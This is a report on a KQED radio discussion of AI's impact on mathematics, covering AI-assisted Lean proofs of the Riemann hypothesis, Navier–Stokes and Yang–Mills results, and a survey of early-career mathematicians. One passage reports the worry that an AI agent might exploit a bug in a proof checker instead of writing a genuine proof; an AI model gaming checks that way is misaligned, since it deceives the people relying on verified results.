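# KQED's December 2026 discussion of whether AI has changed mathematics forever

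## The programme, its guests and the background

*Has AI Changed the Field of Mathematics Forever?* is an episode of *Forum*, a live call-in radio programme from KQED, the public broadcaster for the San Francisco Bay Area. It aired on Tuesday 1 December 2026 at 9 a.m. The host, Alexis Madrigal, had three guests: Steven Strogatz, a Cornell University mathematician best known for explaining the subject to the public, and two graduate students, Hanna Mularczyk of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Henry Bosch of Stanford University. They discussed where human mathematicians stand now that artificial intelligence (AI) can settle questions people had worked on for decades without success.

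*Forum* is a general-interest programme that Madrigal and Mina Kim take turns hosting. KQED's *Listen to Forum* lists its subjects as politics, science, entertainment and the arts. For this episode, KQED started from three problems that, in its words, AI has "purported to solve": the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, and Yang–Mills existence. All three are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. KQED then asked what role human mathematicians will play in discovery, and whether there is even a place for them.

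Nearly all the questions listed under the programme's title are about people, although the title itself is about a field. KQED also said it would ask the guests what mathematics means to them, how AI is changing their relationship with it, and what lies ahead for their careers. The distinction matters because a field can do well on some measures, such as producing more theorems sooner, while the people in it do badly.

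Madrigal opened by describing mathematics as "in turmoil" and said that over the past year the top AI models had solved long-standing problems that human mathematicians had been unable to solve. The copy of the transcript used for this report stops during those opening remarks, so the guests' views below come from what they published or said elsewhere.

### The guests

Strogatz holds Cornell's Winokur professorship for the public understanding of science and mathematics. He has written for *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*, and he hosts a podcast for the science magazine *Quanta* (Hamilton, 2025, *Steven Strogatz Sees Hidden Unity in a World Full of Math*). His interest in machines and proof dates back to at least 2022, when he interviewed Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London about Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs (Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of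 Why*, 2022). In July 2026 he co-hosted a live panel on AI for *The Joy of Why* at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

By October, Radiolab had built an episode, *Math Vs Machine*, around Strogatz. Radiolab says he watched AI go from struggling with basic arithmetic to solving problems that baffle the world's best mathematicians in under four years, and now grapples with the thought that humans may be running out of time to understand the world. It also lists "Mathematics Isn't Just a Game to Let A.I. Solve", an essay that he and Alex Townsend, his co-author on the book *Big Math*, published in *The New York Times* in September. He was an obvious person to invite, though he has a named chair and any effect of AI on the academic job market will mostly fall on other people.

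Mularczyk, another of the guests, co-wrote *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), which reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. The project began at MIT in September 2026 as a survey of the department's own graduate students, which led to an open letter to the department. The three widened it because the leading voices on AI had been famous mathematicians, including winners of the Fields Medal (the subject's most prestigious prize), who could speculate "from the safety of a secure job". Mularczyk could therefore bring many other early-career researchers' views to the programme, but Brandenberger and colleagues warn readers against looking for a single view among young mathematicians, since their respondents' opinions vary a great deal.

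KQED describes Bosch only as a graduate student in mathematics at Stanford, and it may have invited him mostly for that reason. He is local to KQED's audience, his career is still ahead of him, and Stanford had held a symposium on AI and the future of mathematics that spring, which The Stanford Daily covered in *‘Like space aliens landing’*. The guests were two students and one professor, which tilted the list towards the people with most at stake. KQED invited nobody from an AI lab (a company that builds leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), and no mathematician who had left a university to work at one, though several have made that move.

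*Forum*'s discussion followed several months of coverage of the subject. In September, Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* described mathematicians finding out what happens when machines surpass the most brilliant human minds. In early October, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reported grief and anger in the profession, and a search for new ideas about what it should do next. That month KQED also released *Is Math a Canary in the AI Coal Mine?*, in which the mathematician Bryna Kra discussed whether other fields would follow mathematics. In November, Chu's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (2026) reported on a discussion at MIT that covered the quality of AI mathematics, the strain on research norms, and the prospects of mathematicians who embrace AI and of the "AI vegans" who abstain from it.

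### What research mathematicians do

Research mathematicians work on questions whose answers nobody knows, unlike the textbook problems most people solve at school. Such a question is usually a conjecture, a precise statement that nobody has proved or disproved. Mathematicians then look for a proof, in which each step follows logically from the axioms, earlier results or previous steps. Once someone proves a conjecture, it becomes a theorem.

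A small example shows the standard of certainty in mathematics. Two odd numbers always add up to an even number, but checking a million pairs would not prove it, because infinitely many pairs would remain. A proof instead uses the fact that every odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so the two can be written as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1. Their sum is 2m + 2n + 2, or 2(m + n + 1), which is even whatever m and n are, so the proof covers every pair. Disproving a general statement can be much quicker, since a single counterexample is enough.

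Research problems have the same form but are much harder. One that has become a standard example in discussions of AI comes from optimization, the study of how to find the lowest value of a function. If you think of the function f as a landscape, the usual method, gradient descent, measures the slope where you stand and steps downhill. Each new point is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − s∇f(xₖ), where ∇f is the slope and s sets the length of the step. This works but can be slow. In 1983 the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov proposed adding momentum. His method first continues a little way in the direction of the last step, to yₖ = xₖ + βₖ(xₖ − xₖ₋₁), where βₖ sets how far, and then steps downhill from there to xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − s∇f(yₖ). Momentum gets you down faster, but it might also make you overshoot. Nesterov could not prove that the points always settle on a lowest point rather than swinging round it for ever,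 and nobody else managed to for 42 years.

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians have to decide which questions are worth asking, find definitions that make them tractable, try examples, and explain the results to people who might use them. They disagree about how much of the subject's value lies in each part of this work, and much of the current argument about AI is that older disagreement made more urgent.

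When mathematicians think they have a proof, they write a paper, usually post it online as a preprint, and send it to a journal. The journal's editors ask other specialists to judge whether the argument is correct, new and interesting enough to print. This process, called peer review, is mostly unpaid and can take a year or more for a long paper. It relies on a shared norm that authors show their working so that anyone can check it and build on it. AI labs do not always follow this norm. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at the Eindhoven University of Technology, gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that this system had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

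Mathematicians also build their careers on papers. A doctorate in the United States typically takes five or six years, during which a student learns a specialty and proves something new under an adviser's guidance. Postdoctoral posts follow, often lasting two or three years each, and many people hold more than one. The next step is a tenure-track job, a trial period of several years as a junior professor, after which the university decides whether to grant tenure, meaning a permanent post. At each stage there are more candidates than places, and a committee reads letters of recommendation and looks at what each candidate has proved. An early-career mathematician, which here means a graduate student or a postdoctoral researcher, can easily be thirty-five before knowing whether they will get a permanent post. Because committees treat theorems as evidence of talent, mathematicians have reason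 to worry about machines that can produce them.

### How AI produces proofs

A language model is a program that generates text a small piece at a time. Its makers train it on an enormous amount of writing, including textbooks and research papers, by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the next piece of text well. They then train it on problems whose answers they can check, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Recent models write out long stretches of reasoning before they give an answer, trying one approach and dropping it for another. This process doesn't guarantee that each step follows from the last, so a model can produce a well-written proof with a false step in the middle.

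Ernest Ryu, an optimization theorist at the University of California, Los Angeles, got round this by doing the checking himself. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he put Nesterov's problem to ChatGPT one evening in October 2025. The proofs it returned were wrong every time, but each contained correct partial results. Ryu kept only those and fed them back in with a new prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof for a simplified version of the problem. A few days later he had the full result, which showed that the points do settle. He considered it good enough for a top optimization journal even without the use of AI. He has since taken leave from his university to work at OpenAI.

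Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich told Quanta Magazine that virtually nobody with mathematical training would make as many basic mistakes as the models do in such exchanges while also coming up with subtle, original and correct ideas. Some of his colleagues gave up on the models for that reason. Schmitt kept using them because he thought he could ignore the bad ideas and take the good ones.

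Sometimes AI is useful because it gives mathematicians a new way to see a problem. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues were studying how spheres sit inside certain high-dimensional spaces, and had noticed a pattern appearing much earlier than they expected from theory. They gave a simple case to two systems built on Google's Gemini model. The systems produced a correct proof, clear enough to follow line by line, which revealed a structure the mathematicians had not seen. From this they worked out how the general argument should go, sketched it, and had the model fill in the details. Vakil first told Quanta Magazine that he would have found the proof himself given enough time, then said he was not sure.

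An AI agent takes over much of what Ryu did by hand. It is a language model that works through many steps with tools, alone or in a team, without a person directing each step. In the basic design, one part of the system proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes, and the system uses the criticism to try again until a solution passes the check or the budget runs out. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which Thang Luong presented at the Stanford symposium, works this way in ordinary mathematical prose. The Stanford Daily describes it as generating, verifying and revising its solutions. Verification is the weak point, because a checker that is also a language model can miss the same flaw as the proposer.

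One way to avoid the problem is to search for things that a computer can score exactly. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses Gemini to write short programs that construct mathematical objects, keeps the programs that score best, and varies them to get the next generation. Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems in the first half of 2025. It improved slightly on the best known answer in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert in the right area might have got any of these results in a few months. The team was getting them in a day or two, often outside their expertise.

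AlphaEvolve also shows how oddly people and machines could divide the work at that stage. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians wanted large values of the d-invariant, a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. If you rank the possible orderings of the deck by which swaps lead from one to another, the orderings that lie between two given ones form an interval, and the d-invariant measures, loosely, how complicated that interval is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that when the number of cards was a power of two, the program shrank to about five lines, which was short enough to analyse. The group then worked out that the program was building hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the cube, although nobody had asked it to look for them. Geordie Williamson, who was also in the group, said the structure had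 been in front of mathematicians for 50 years.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Most recent formal proofs (proofs in a computer language, so that a program can check every step) are written in it. To prove in Lean that the sum of two odd numbers is even, you would declare two whole numbers a and b, state that a = 2m + 1 and b = 2n + 1 for some whole numbers m and n, and state the goal, that a + b is twice some whole number. You would then supply that number, m + n + 1, and justify the algebra. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules. Serious theorems rest on thousands of earlier ones, so amateur and professional volunteers around the world have spent years translating the foundations of mathematics into Lean. A person still has to read the definitions, because the program can't check whether the formal statement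 matches what the mathematician meant.

For most of Lean's history, the obstacle was translating mathematics into it, which was slow and finicky and took real mathematical knowledge. Language models can now do much of the translation themselves, a process mathematicians call autoformalization. Lean doesn't generate ideas, but it can reliably check the ones a model proposes, which can't be trusted on their own. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI without validation is too unreliable for any serious use. He also thought that formalizing a significant fraction of mathematics was now feasible for the first time.

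### What "changed" could mean

KQED's title covers at least four questions: whether AI has changed what people and machines can prove, how mathematicians do research, what institutions reward, and why anyone does mathematics.

The question of what AI models can prove is the easiest to settle, because proofs can be checked, and its answer has changed the fastest. In April 2026 Tao compared the models to little jumping robots that might get up a six-foot wall but were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". In September OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

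Mathematicians who don't work on famous problems may be more aware of how AI has changed their daily routine. By that April, Gómez-Serrano estimated that about two-thirds of his working time involved AI. Williamson said he could run in 20 minutes an experiment that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier, though most of the time it doesn't work. Tao expected mathematicians to begin attacking thousands of problems at once and doing statistics on the results, which would be a strange way to work for people used to spending years on one problem.

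Journals, hiring committees, universities and funding agencies control the rewards. None of them has to change its rules because a model got better, but they do have to decide what a paper is now evidence of. Vakil asked about his own proof, "Who is that idea due to?" and did not have an answer. The same question is harder for a hiring committee with two hundred applications to read. Brandenberger and colleagues address their appeal on behalf of younger researchers to editors, committees and faculty.

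AI could also change people's reasons for doing mathematics, and no theorem will settle whether it has. Williamson, who is enthusiastic about AI and has worked with it for years, told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is a craft to which people have dedicated their lives, and that its value may be greatly diminished. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, a Fields medallist, spoke of valuable things in the culture of mathematics that he would like to keep. This change could happen without the others. Even if models proved everything, a department could go on hiring exactly as before, and a student with a good chance of a job there might no longer want it.

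## Which problems AI has solved, and what counts as solved

KQED used the same phrase, "purported to solve", for three problems whose status differed by the day of the broadcast. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had answered the Navier–Stokes question as the Clay Institute wrote it, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had followed with a stronger result. OpenAI had also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but that is only half of the prize problem, and the other half seems to be still open. Computers have checked the proofs in all three cases, so "purported" is too cautious for the theorems. It better fits some of the other mathematics that OpenAI released in October.

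### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Near a large number t, about one whole number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Integrating 1/ln t from 0 to x therefore gives an estimate, li(x), of how many primes there are up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to 1,000,000, and li(1,000,000) is about 78,628, which is 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the gap stays below √x·ln(x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. At a million this bound is 1,000 × 13.8 / 25.1, or about 550, well above the actual gap of 130. Anyone with a computer can check the bound at a million, but the hard part was to prove that it holds for every x in that range.

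Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis in a different form in 1859. He studied the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function has exactly one natural extension to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

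Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the gap between li(x) and the true count of primes, and its height grows like x raised to the real part of the zero. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so a zero at 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6. A single zero off the line would therefore eventually break the bound. When x is 10²⁴, for example, x to the power 0.6 is about 250 times as large as √x.

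Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a number theorist and Harvard junior fellow who now works at Anthropic, and says he worked on the argument with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem, bounding the number of points on a curve in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times at each of the points. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each point, there can be at most d/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a very long chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another.

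Alpöge posted 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, instead of a paper. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to post it. The code ends in five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four include the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study how primes are distributed in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. Headlines about the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis refer only to these functions, though number theorists often use that name for much broader families.

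Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files by that afternoon, and several separately written checking programs had accepted the proof by the evening (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof and declared "full confidence" in the result (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code themselves.

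Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used the university's servers to run another check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all of the files compiled, that Lean's own checker accepted every one, and that an independent checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations on which the five theorems depend without finding an error. A few of the slowest runs on the original proof were still going on 22 November, but they mattered less after 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's group had gotten it through six different checkers by the next day.

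### What a Lean check guarantees

If Lean's kernel, its small core program, works properly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof or whether anyone has read it. This is why 17 million lines of machine-written code could settle the most famous question in mathematics within two days.

People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem everyone cares about. Kevin Buzzard, who has spent years putting mathematics into Lean, explained how in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, eight days before Alpöge's announcement. He asks whether the formal statement matches the one in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. His example of a bad statement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural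 numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will ever compile, even though it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

Mistakes are more dangerous when they make a statement too easy. Suppose you want to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and you write this:

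```
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → n = p + q
```

The last arrow should have been an "and". As written, the theorem requires only two numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n. Using 4 for both works, because 4 isn't prime and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. Lean will accept a one-line proof, and you'll have a checked theorem called "goldbach" that doesn't state Goldbach's conjecture.

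The Riemann proof is about as safe from this problem as a proof can be. Its statement takes two lines of Lean: if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition of ζ comes from Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis well before anyone had a proof to fit it to. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same as Mathlib's. Some indirect evidence comes from volunteers who, Maier reports, combined the proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, a classical statement about sums of divisors already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

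Other theorems need far more reading. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems, takes over 10,000 lines of Lean just to state, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions. The AI company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. The definitions that matter there take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. That is a decent argument, since a random slip in a long definition will usually make a theorem false and unprovable, but the Goldbach example shows how it can fail.

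Someone also has to check the axioms. Lean lets an author assume a statement without proof, or leave a gap marked "sorry" to fill in later, so a careless or dishonest author could assume the result they claimed to prove. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list has only the three standard axioms of ordinary mathematics in Lean: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects can be treated as the same object.

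A bug in the kernel would be the worst failure. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof, though Breitner had never seen one try this without being told to. The defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they're unlikely to share the same flaw. Breitner had just built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

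### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. If u is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In the first, the term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion into smaller and smaller regions, while ν∇²u describes friction smoothing it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether friction always prevents blowup, in which a flow that starts out smooth reaches infinite speed in a finite time.

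The Clay Institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, sets out four statements and accepts a proof of any one. Two say that smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force, one for fluid filling all of space and the other for a periodic flow. The other two say that smooth solutions can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. Fefferman thus made either answer as easy to prove as he reasonably could. OpenAI proved that solutions can break down under a smooth force, which answers the prize question as written.

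The force has to be smooth, because an infinitely violent push would trivially produce infinite speed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising approach to blowup for this family of equations, but their forces were too rough. On 8 September, Alpöge and Buckmaster used the approach with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, and Tao (2026) explained the idea on Mastodon the same day. The construction adds small, localized ripples to a flow. The larger, slower motion amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate the flow, and the construction then adds finer ripples to those. It repeats this faster and faster as the moment of blowup approaches.

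Later that day, OpenAI announced a result for Navier–Stokes itself. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematicians and the company disagree about how much the solution drew on Buckmaster's work. A Computational Complexity blog post from the following day, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), reported that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean.

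The company also released a written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that this written proof doesn't correspond to the Lean proof. The theorem still stands, because the Lean proof establishes it alone, but readers can't assume that the computer has checked the steps in the written proof.

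OpenAI's theorem also left open the possibility that a fluid could blow up when pushed in exactly the right way but stay smooth forever when left alone, in which case Fefferman's optimistic and pessimistic statements would both be true. Alpöge and Buckmaster ruled that out on 20 November by proving blowup with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports heavy use of AI for both proofs and a Lean version of each. For Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster first used a computer to find an approximate flow that keeps repeating its own shape at smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

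None of this will change weather forecasts. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, when the problem was still open, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and atmospheric scientists already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do. A proof either way would interest them but wouldn't radically change how they work. The problem matters mainly because of the methods people invent while trying to solve it.

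### Yang–Mills

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a new type of physical theory in 1954, and physicists now use theories of this type for the forces inside the atom, including the strong force, which holds protons and neutrons together. The strong force's particles, the gluons, have no rest mass, but Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* ("Yang–Mills theory in simple words") that nearly all the mass of ordinary matter comes from the motion of particles and the energy of their interactions. Physicists can calculate such effects and test them in accelerators, but nobody had shown that the theory they use is mathematically sound.

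To solve the prize problem, you have to prove that a quantum Yang–Mills theory satisfying a precise set of axioms exists in four-dimensional spacetime for every suitable symmetry group (technically, every compact simple gauge group). You also have to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that everything except empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy Δ > 0. The mass gap would explain why a theory built from massless gluons yields only particles with mass.

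OpenAI announced a proof of existence in late October. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese column of 27 October, lists claims about pure Yang–Mills theory, then the full theory of the strong force, including quarks, and finally a theory that would extend the Standard Model of particle physics to extremely small distances. The columnist writes that OpenAI had answered only half of the question.

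OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chairs the committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. On 3 November, the committee reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it was checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof were the standard ones. Mathematicians grew impatient. According to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), the committee planned to release the Lean version first and hold back 1,147 pages of written proof. The Lean version went online on 10 November.

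In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues described the kind of problem Buzzard had warned about. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. Computer checking could not reveal this, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. There is therefore a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, and specialists have confirmed that the proof is about the right object.

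Little else is public. Douglas and colleagues released everything else they had from OpenAI on the same day, but marked each item as unassessed. Their statement covers existence but does not mention a mass gap. On 1 December, the day of KQED's programme, Antipov was still telling readers that physics had a million-dollar puzzle. KQED's wording, "Yang–Mills existence", is accurate, but a listener could easily take it to mean the whole prize problem.

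### Other results in 2026

The three prize problems came at the end of a busy year. AI models also produced these results:

- May: a result on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- July: a result on the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map given by polynomials has an inverse that is also given by polynomials.
- August: ten results from OpenAI. An unreleased version of Claude also made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, though Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* was quick to add that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.
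- 4 September: a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved this theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was the translation into Lean. Anthropic says that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.
- 6 October: OpenAI's release of 722 papers at once.
- Late October: two further announcements from OpenAI alongside Yang–Mills. According to DoNews, one was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture about sets containing a line segment in every direction. The other was a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be.

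The October release is the hardest to summarize because its items vary so much. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of the companies, described the manuscripts as "purporting to contain solutions" to high-profile problems in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), and here the wording is fair for many of them. The number of solutions depends on how you count. Torres, following Quanta Magazine, gives 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. The release contains 722 papers, so presumably many of them share a result with another paper.

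Buzzard counted 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise; it had posted whatever code it had. OpenAI has since retracted three papers that came without Lean code, because of a sign error. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining formal proofs to fail his tests, but nobody had yet run the tests on many of them.

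### Five senses of "solved"

People use "solved" to mean at least five things: someone has announced a proof, a computer has checked it, referees have accepted it for a journal, mathematicians understand it, or the Clay Institute has paid out. These used to happen more or less in order, though the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize problem solved before 2026, was already a partial exception. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent about three years filling in the details, and in 2010 the Clay Institute awarded him the prize, which he refused. AI has now made it possible to have a proof that is certainly correct but that nobody can explain.

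| Result | Announced | Formally checked | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Yes, by many people and several checkers | Not from end to end by anyone, including Alpöge |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | 8 September | Yes, though the written proof differs from the Lean one | General approach known from earlier work on related equations |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | 20 November | Yes | Strategy broadly clear, but the paper needs rewriting |
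| Yang–Mills existence | Late October | Yes, after the committee wrote stronger tests | Review and explanation still under way |
| Yang–Mills mass gap | No | No | No |

An announcement alone is weak evidence that a problem has been solved. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Careful people had taken Masullo's draft seriously, but it had no Lean version. Alpöge's proof would have been much harder to read, but because it had a Lean version, nobody needed to read it to know that it was right.

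Refereeing has barely begun, since the oldest of these proofs is three months old and the Riemann proof has no finished paper to send to a journal. Lean has taken over checking correctness, which used to be the longest part of a referee's job. It does not judge whether a paper describes its theorem accurately or credits earlier work, as referees also do. The Yang–Mills committee checked both, and concluded that the original formal theorem was too weak and that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

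Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how "digested", or well understood, each one was. The Euler proof came first, because people can read it, then Navier–Stokes, then Riemann. Rubinstein has started to explain the Riemann proof in a guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, from 22 November, is 265 pages long. The guide reduces the hypothesis to two estimates and one main inequality about prime powers. It proves the estimates from known theorems, but it reduces the inequality to thirteen assumptions and doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean code proves all thirteen, so the gaps are in the explanation and not in the proof. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument enormously.

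The prize will take longest, because the Clay Institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and then general acceptance by mathematicians. That makes late 2028 about the earliest a prize could be awarded for any of these results. It also isn't clear who should receive the money. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules predate this kind of AI and that the institute had not yet decided what to do about Alpöge and Claude.

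## The survey of young mathematicians

Graduate students and postdocs soon have to decide whether to stay in mathematics. The best evidence of which way they are leaning is a survey that Mularczyk ran with Anna Brandenberger and Dora Woodruff in the autumn of 2026. On questions about their careers and motivation, pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than seven to one. That gap is probably too wide to be explained by who responded. The survey is much weaker evidence of how many young mathematicians will leave.

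### From MIT to nearly 60 institutions

The three discuss the results of the MIT-only survey in their open letter on the department's website. That survey had ended by 17 September, when they opened a second one to hear from more people and ask more about how young mathematicians use AI and about their ethical worries outside mathematics.

For the second survey, Brandenberger and colleagues used a Google form that stayed open until 8 October. They asked people they knew at other universities to send it round their departments, often through a mailing list. It also spread by word of mouth and in group chats for conferences and workshops. Any graduate student or postdoc in mathematics or a neighbouring field could answer, and 268 did. About 85% were graduate students, and the other 40 or so were postdocs. Most respondents worked in pure mathematics and most were in the United States, with others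 in Canada, India, the Netherlands, Germany, England and France.

The answers were anonymous. Several respondents worried that even their affiliation would identify them, so the three don't publish the list of institutions. As a result, outsiders can't tell how many of the 268 respondents came from MIT, or from a handful of large departments.

Respondents could also write comments and choose whether Brandenberger and colleagues could quote them. There were too many comments to print, so the three picked about half at random. The selection therefore didn't favor dramatic comments, although people with strong feelings were presumably more likely to write one.

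### Careers and motivation

Brandenberger and colleagues present most of their results as charts. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* and Romero's (2026) *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* each give figures for several of these results, and the figures agree wherever both cover the same result.

| Question | Answers | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
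| Has your chance of staying in academic mathematics gone up or down? | 266 | 69.9% down | about 9% up |
| Will AI make it harder or easier for you to get a tenure-track job? | 262 | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 263 | about 77% less | about 10% more |
| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | 230 | 54.8% no | about 31% yes |

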